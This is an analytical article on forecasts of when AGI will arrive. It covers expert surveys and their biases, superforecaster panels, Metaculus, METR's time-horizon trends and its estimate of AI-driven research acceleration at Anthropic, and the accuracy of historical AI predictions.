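In 2023, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at six leading conferences and journals. It wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and got responses from 15% of the people at those working addresses. For the next survey, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

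A low response rate leaves a lot of room for bias, though it doesn't prove there is any. Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047. If everyone else would have said 0%, the average for the whole group is 7.5%, and if they would all have said 100%, it is 92.5%. Nobody believes either extreme, but if the others would have said 40%, the true average is 41.5%, and the date at which it reaches 50% moves later. Having thousands of respondents doesn't reduce the possible bias, which depends on whether the people who didn't reply think differently.

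A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers with little concern about AI's dangers may not have opened the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics objected to how the questions were framed, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said he declined to take part after reading them.

Katja Grace answers many of these complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Respondents could claim $50. AI Impacts decided to offer this to everyone after a pilot in which it promised payment to one group of 1,003 researchers but not to another. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit partway through because they objected to the questions. Grace also cites an analysis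 of 199 surveys which suggests that a response rate of around 10% is normal for a list of over 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

AI Impacts also looked up information about the people who had not replied. Compared with the average person on the list, women were 66% as likely to take part, authors with more than 1,000 citations 69% as likely, and people who had taken their first degree in Asia 84% as likely. In every survey up to 2023, this last group expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America, so correcting for their lower response rate would move the date earlier.

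Its strongest test for response bias concerns the people who care most about AI's dangers. Only about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that people with a special interest in the subject didn't inflate the risk figures, but it is little help in judging the dates. Researchers who find progress thrilling may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about the future of AI than those who think the field is stuck, which could bias the dates even if neither group has thought about extinction.

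According to the 2024 survey, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers have seen the newest systems, but they also have money and reputations invested in fast progress, so including more of them might not have made the date more accurate.

### Superforecasters and the LEAP panel

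Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to address this by also recruiting superforecasters, people with top records in scored tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. To have a way of settling whether AGI had arrived, it asked when Nick Bostrom would say that it had. The superforecasters thought he probably would not say so by 2050.

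The institute started a larger project, usually called LEAP, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and others. The early rounds drew on 339 experts, including 119 who worked on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Many questions concern events in the next few years, so the institute can check whose forecasts were right and whose forecasts of more distant events deserve more trust.

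*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, reports forecasts of AGI that LEAP's members made that April and May. It sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

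News reports tend to drop the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts believe. A person who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and even odds that it will have come by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$$

by 2050. To reach 50%, this person needs another ten percentage points. If the 40 points that remain before 2100 are spread evenly over those fifty years, that takes about twelve more years, and the unconditional median is around 2062. This is only a rough guide to the panel's view, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

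Even so, the panel looks more cautious than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, who gave HLMI even odds by 2042. The difference in dates understates the contrast, because HLMI includes physical work, which LEAP's AGI does not, and the panel answered some sixteen months later, after a period of rapid progress. Part of the difference may be because panellists need to agree that AGI exists, and it could exist for several years before most of them were willing to call it that.

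LEAP's experts also disagree widely. In 2025, they forecast the chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. Their professions explain little of this disagreement. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found a statistically significant difference in 32. Chance alone should produce about 20, so some of the differences may be real. Because the professions differ so little, the lack of company researchers in AI Impacts' sample is less of a worry, at least for ordinary staff.

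The heads of three AI companies expected AGI well before the median LEAP expert did. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested five to ten years, possibly the lower end of that range. All three were raising money or recruiting staff on the basis of these expectations.

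### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

One of LEAP's most quoted results was wrong as first published. In 2025, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario falls between the two. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

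In November 2025, readers pointed out two mistakes. Panellists would choose the scenario that *best matched* reality, so a world could count as rapid without fitting the whole description. More seriously, the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not for the probability of each scenario.

The two can come apart completely. Let $p_w$ be the probability that a respondent gives to each possible state of the world $w$, and $s_w$ the share of panellists who would call that state rapid. The respondent's best estimate of the rapid vote is

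$$\sum_w p_w s_w.$$

The published average doesn't reveal how likely the panellists think rapid progress is, because they were forecasting the share of experts who will call progress rapid. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to be impressed enough to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to vote for it if it happens and nobody to vote for it otherwise. The average doesn't show how many experts hold each view. Similarly, a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote in an election may be 90% likely to win.

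The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the report and its summary. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The mistake doesn't affect the 2026 forecast of AGI in the same way, because the 80% there is a probability, although it is the probability that a majority will agree.

Karger (2026), a separate working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports the probabilities that economists, AI experts and superforecasters gave to similar scenarios. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists on average gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. They gave 47% to moderate progress, which includes semi-autonomous laboratories and high-quality novels, and the remaining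 39% to slower progress. They therefore thought at least moderate progress was more likely than not, yet the median economist expected the share of people in the labour force to fall by only 1.6% over the next five years.

### Metaculus and smaller groups

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. It scores its users and combines their predictions into a single figure for each question. Its list of questions on AGI gave these dates on 26 July 2026:

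| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| "First general AI system" | October 2032 | About 1,900 |

Metaculus settles both questions with lists of specific tests. The weaker system has to hold a convincing typed conversation, do well at school mathematics and learn an old video game, among other things. The stronger one has to pass as human in a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a complicated model car. People can check whether a machine has passed these tests, but it might pass every one and still be unable to run a hospital or a research group. A forecaster could therefore accept Metaculus's 2032 and LEAP's 2050 without contradiction. The Metaculus figure also changes whenever a user updates a forecast, whereas a survey's results stay fixed once people have answered it.

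Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose to forecast AGI may be unusually impressed by it. Such self-selection is a greater concern with small groups. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent tournament records, published a forecast in January 2023 that put AGI considerably earlier than the superforecasters of 2022 had. Their good record on elections and wars is some reason to listen to them, but those questions resolve within months. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. Many of them work on AI safety, and expecting AGI soon is one of the main reasons people enter that field.

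Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. Only 3.9% thought it could never be built. The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for.

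The poll is much too small to weigh against AI Impacts' surveys, and people who answer an online poll from a news site may not be typical of the field. About two-thirds of respondents thought that AGI existed or would within five years, and 52.4% thought that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 103 respondents must have given both answers. Those respondents expected AGI soon, or even thought it had already arrived, despite believing that current methods are not enough.

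## What do recent trends in AI imply about the date?

Besides surveying what people expect of AI, forecasters can measure AI systems year after year, fit a line through the results and extend it. The date they get depends heavily on what they measure and which years they fit. It also depends on whether AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR, where Cotra works, reported that this speedup had probably begun at one leading company.

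### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model with a four-hour horizon would fail about half of four-hour tasks, though it might spend only ten minutes on one.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combines three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single steps of a software developer's work, each of which takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The third set, HCAST, fills much of the gap in difficulty between them. METR timed people with relevant expertise as they did the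 tasks.

METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the curve gives the model a chance of success of

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when $t = h$.

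A model's success rate usually falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon is 27 minutes. Those two points imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58. On that curve, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes, although a fitted curve is least trustworthy at its ends.

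The table gives METR's 50% horizons for some leading models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

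The figure for Opus 4.5 is higher than The Decoder's because METR revised its tasks in January 2026. The 2025 figures may be somewhat too high, because in March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR also warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models succeeded at more of the tasks.

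The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. A few months later, METR suggested a doubling time of four months for that faster period. Its January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. The revised doubling time was 89 days for models released since 2024.

METR has been unable to extend the series reliably since May 2026. When it added Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its tasks cannot support measurements above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly every task, it fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

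The trend's smoothness may also be less impressive than it looks. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly stay on the trend. METR also tends to add models it expects to advance the frontier. These are good reasons not to treat the doubling time as a law, but they can't account for the growth in task length from seconds to hours.

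Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a score with no fixed maximum. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A point doesn't correspond to any amount of work, so the index can show whether progress is speeding up but not, by itself, when a machine could replace a researcher.

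### From sixteen hours to a year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 requires 125-fold growth, or $\log_2 125 \approx 7$ doublings. Counting from March 2026, the three doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Horizon reaches one work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | 28 months | Mid-2028 |
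| 7 months | 49 months | Early 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by more than two years. The fast rate describes recent models best, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been putting a rising share of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

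An error in the starting value matters less. If Mythos Preview's real horizon was 32 hours, one doubling had already happened, so each date moves three to seven months earlier. A 20% error moves the dates by two months at most.

Reliability matters more, because few employers would accept a year's work that had a 50% chance of being useless. If the 80% horizon stays about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5, reaching a work-year at 80% reliability takes another 3.4 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that moves the date from mid-2028 to the second half of 2029.

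All of METR's original tasks involved software or research, and a program could check many of the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used weaker data to examine other abilities, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for using a computer were far shorter than those for coding. Even within software, a year's work involves discovering what a customer wants and changing the plan when it turns out to be wrong. Nobody has tested a model on hundreds of such projects, so a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year's work, can't be taken entirely literally.

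In May 2025, Second Thoughts argued from the gap between test scores and real ability that METR's trend was little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The point about AGI still holds, but the exception has held up poorly because progress has been faster than the trend. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour would have given less than four hours by March 2026.

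### When AI does the research

A straight extrapolation leaves out Good's intelligence explosion, in which better machines design still better ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months once AI agents automate AI research. Better AI adds to the supply of research, but each improvement may take more research than the last, so whether that happens depends on which effect is stronger.

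Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that each doubling of their efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Let $d$ be the factor by which the research needed for one doubling exceeds the research needed for the doubling before. Let $a$ measure how much research depends on labour, so that twice the labour produces $2^a$ times the research. If one doubling takes $T_n$ months, the next takes

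$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{d}{2^a}.$$

Progress accelerates if $d$ is less than $2^a$ and slows if it is more. Starting from a doubling that takes 12 months, the next two take:

| Extra research per doubling | Only labour matters ($a = 1$) | Labour and experiments matter equally ($a = 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% ($d = 1.2$) | 7.2 and 4.3 months | 10.2 and 8.6 months |
| 50% ($d = 1.5$) | 9 and 6.8 months | 12.7 and 13.5 months |
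| 150% ($d = 2.5$) | 15 and 18.8 months | 21.2 and 37.5 months |

In the middle row, the same rise in difficulty gives an explosion if researchers only need time to think, and a slowdown if they also have to wait for computers to test their ideas. More efficient software would allow more experiments on the same chips, and companies also keep buying chips, so progress would probably be faster than the right-hand column shows. The middle entry on the left can't be right for long either, because its doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and something must stop them well before that.

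Thorstad first argues against an explosion on the grounds that progress gets harder over time. He cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, that physical limits eventually apply, and that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess. These arguments are strong against growth that accelerates indefinitely, but much weaker against a burst of two or three years, which might be long enough to take machines from below the best human researchers to far above them.

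Davidson, by contrast, has a simple model that predicts superintelligence in about a year. It assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better software keeps the feedback going without more hardware. Thorstad disputes this assumption, so the model is more useful for showing how fast an explosion would be than for showing that one will happen. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR introduced a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, which they also treated as an open question.

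Evidence about coding doesn't settle the question, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the same work would still take half as long as before. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, implied about its researchers' productivity. If researchers need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold, because they would have moved most of the saved time to other work. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, a much smaller speed-up in coding would produce the same rise. In either case, METR thought the researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive.

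### Inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and staff numbers, and data on how much the company's algorithms had improved, and they held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

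METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

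The estimate depends on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. The company's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to those newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support a case for one jump, at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

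Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including every developer's models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The public ECI shows even less acceleration. It rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, against 14 for the longer trend. But it can't include models that companies keep to themselves, so it will be slow to reflect a change that began inside a company.

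METR also acknowledged that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to "messy" tasks that are hard to define (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

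METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It said it could confidently rule out the obvious alternative, faster growth in training computation. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

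Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the removals on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public still has to take METR's word for its most important causal claim. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

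Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was still mainly helping them do the work, and that fully autonomous contributions might play a larger role soon. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The study is therefore much better evidence that AI speeds up the work than that it can replace the researchers.

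In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into answering. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already asked Anthropic to share the exact questions from an earlier survey and how long people had spent answering them.

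People elsewhere report much smaller gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remembered earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

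Anthropic's official position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research progresses at twice the fastest sustained pace without AI. Its August risk report said the acceleration was still below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, though most of the researchers closest to the question at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

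On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible, since the policy allows the company to act on expected acceleration. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The filing is therefore evidence of what the company believes, but it is little help to anyone else trying to estimate a date.

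### What a doubled pace does to a date

Faster progress brings the expected date of AGI forward even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose that in October 2025 someone thought AGI was ten years away at the pace of the time. If the pace then doubled and stayed there, those ten years of progress would take five, and the forecast would move from October 2035 to October 2030. A speed-up of 1.3 times would move it only to mid-2033, and a speed-up of 3 times would move it to early 2029. This calculation assumes that the whole field moves at Anthropic's pace and that progress on well-specified tasks is the kind required for AGI.

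Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace also implies an enormous change in how quickly researchers work. (She did not work on METR's study or see the hidden evidence.) Overall progress comes from two sources, more training computation and better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Let $s$ be the share of the old growth that came from algorithms. For total growth to double, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

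$$\frac{2 - (1 - s)}{s} = \frac{1 + s}{s}.$$

This is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore estimates roughly a tenfold gain in labour, as if each researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work in a day. She stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

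She notes that ten is close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but METR thought the polls were very weak evidence. Her estimate is also fragile, because squaring the speedup magnifies any error in it. If AI made algorithmic progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same reasoning would give a labour gain of 2.25 before any allowance for harder research, close to what respondents to METR's May survey reported.

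If the gain is tenfold and still growing, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Cotra regards further acceleration as a reasonable default. METR examined algorithms, data and computing and saw no significant obstacle that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study, and it had little confidence in its final view.

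### The AI Futures Project's move to 2027

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its members had since moved their forecasts later. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest among them, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. An SAR is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

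Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected an SAR in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's study was the largest single reason for the change. Four-fifths of a doubling is a speed-up of 1.7 or 1.8 from AI alone, depending on how one divides the doubling. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, a speed-up the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach until five months later.

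They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
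| Davidson's model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI automates coding and then research, and how that affects the pace of later progress. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by that month. To get the February 2027 date, the group discarded every simulated future in which the speed-up came later. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later.

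This is a legitimate way to learn from surprising data, but the surprise may mean that the model is wrong. In the middle case among the surviving runs, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. If AI was speeding up research in some other way, such as by removing drudgery, the pace of progress might double even if no system was close to being able to take over the work. Lifland and colleagues discuss several explanations for the model's failure, but say that they reached no strong conclusions and that their post may contain errors because they published it quickly.

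The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same few months at the same company. The data on automation come from Anthropic, which says that the share of its research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made those ratings. No one has yet measured a second company in the same way, which is how an economist would usually check such data. The only method that relies mainly on staff reports gives the latest date, although one would expect enthusiastic staff to push it earlier.

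The revised forecast has critics on both sides. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September documentation for Opus 5.5. That same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. Naam was writing before METR's report and about a different company, so he and METR could both be right. OpenAI has an incentive to sound optimistic, yet its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project now expects one.

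The confident, impersonal tone of company documents has also drawn suspicion, especially since Anthropic went public on 19 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, published on 2 December, complains that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's account of its research schedule. It quotes a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who wrote that AI still needs people to develop its successor but might soon manage without them. This suspicion applies less to METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, but METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed.

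Someone who accepts METR's central estimate can still doubt that an SAR will occur in 2027. They might give a 75% chance that the speed-up is real and close to twofold, then a 75% chance that AI is the main cause, and then a 60% chance that the feedback stays strong enough to produce an SAR by the end of the year. Multiplying these gives 34%, not counting the chance of an SAR by another route. The 60% is the hardest number to defend, and the published evidence does little to narrow it. Public models should soon provide evidence about the other two. If Anthropic's unreleased systems are as far ahead as METR reports, its releases in the first half of 2027 should raise the ECI noticeably faster than 14 points a year.

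## How accurate have such forecasts been?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of the dates they predicted have passed, and all of those were too early. But on particular tests, AI systems have usually reached a given score well before most forecasters expected.

### The early predictions

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this prediction to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Simon's twenty years ended in 1980, or 1985 counting from the reprint, and Minsky's generation ended in the 1990s.

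I. J. Good changed his date several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century, and in 1970 he predicted 1994, give or take ten years. Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran out in 2023, but the last year in his range, 2030, is still to come.

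Muehlhauser (2016) found many of these predictions for Open Philanthropy and read them in context. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon, for example, expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. He predicted what machines would be able to do, without claiming that they would do all of it more cheaply.

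The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made a careless error elsewhere, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". John McCarthy, who helped found the field, told a reporter in 1977 that he thought AI would take "five to 500 years".

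A survey from 1972 gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Among the British and American computer scientists who answered, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so more than half of them were too optimistic, though the 42% may still be right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* concludes that these researchers were not much more optimistic than modern ones. Respondents to AI Impacts' own 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years.

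Experts did not keep promising human-level AI every decade. Muehlhauser knew of only three forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. In 34 cases, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is close enough to make the work seem important, but nobody can check it soon.

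Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives further evidence against the law. If the law were true, older people would expect AI sooner, but the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait is −0.017, which is practically zero.

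The study's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. It rested on a mistake, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong counted again by profession:

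| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, though each group was small. They may have known more, or optimists may be more likely to choose that work.

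AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and some other unsuitable entries, but the median date stayed at 2030. These 65 are still far from independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Public statements also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

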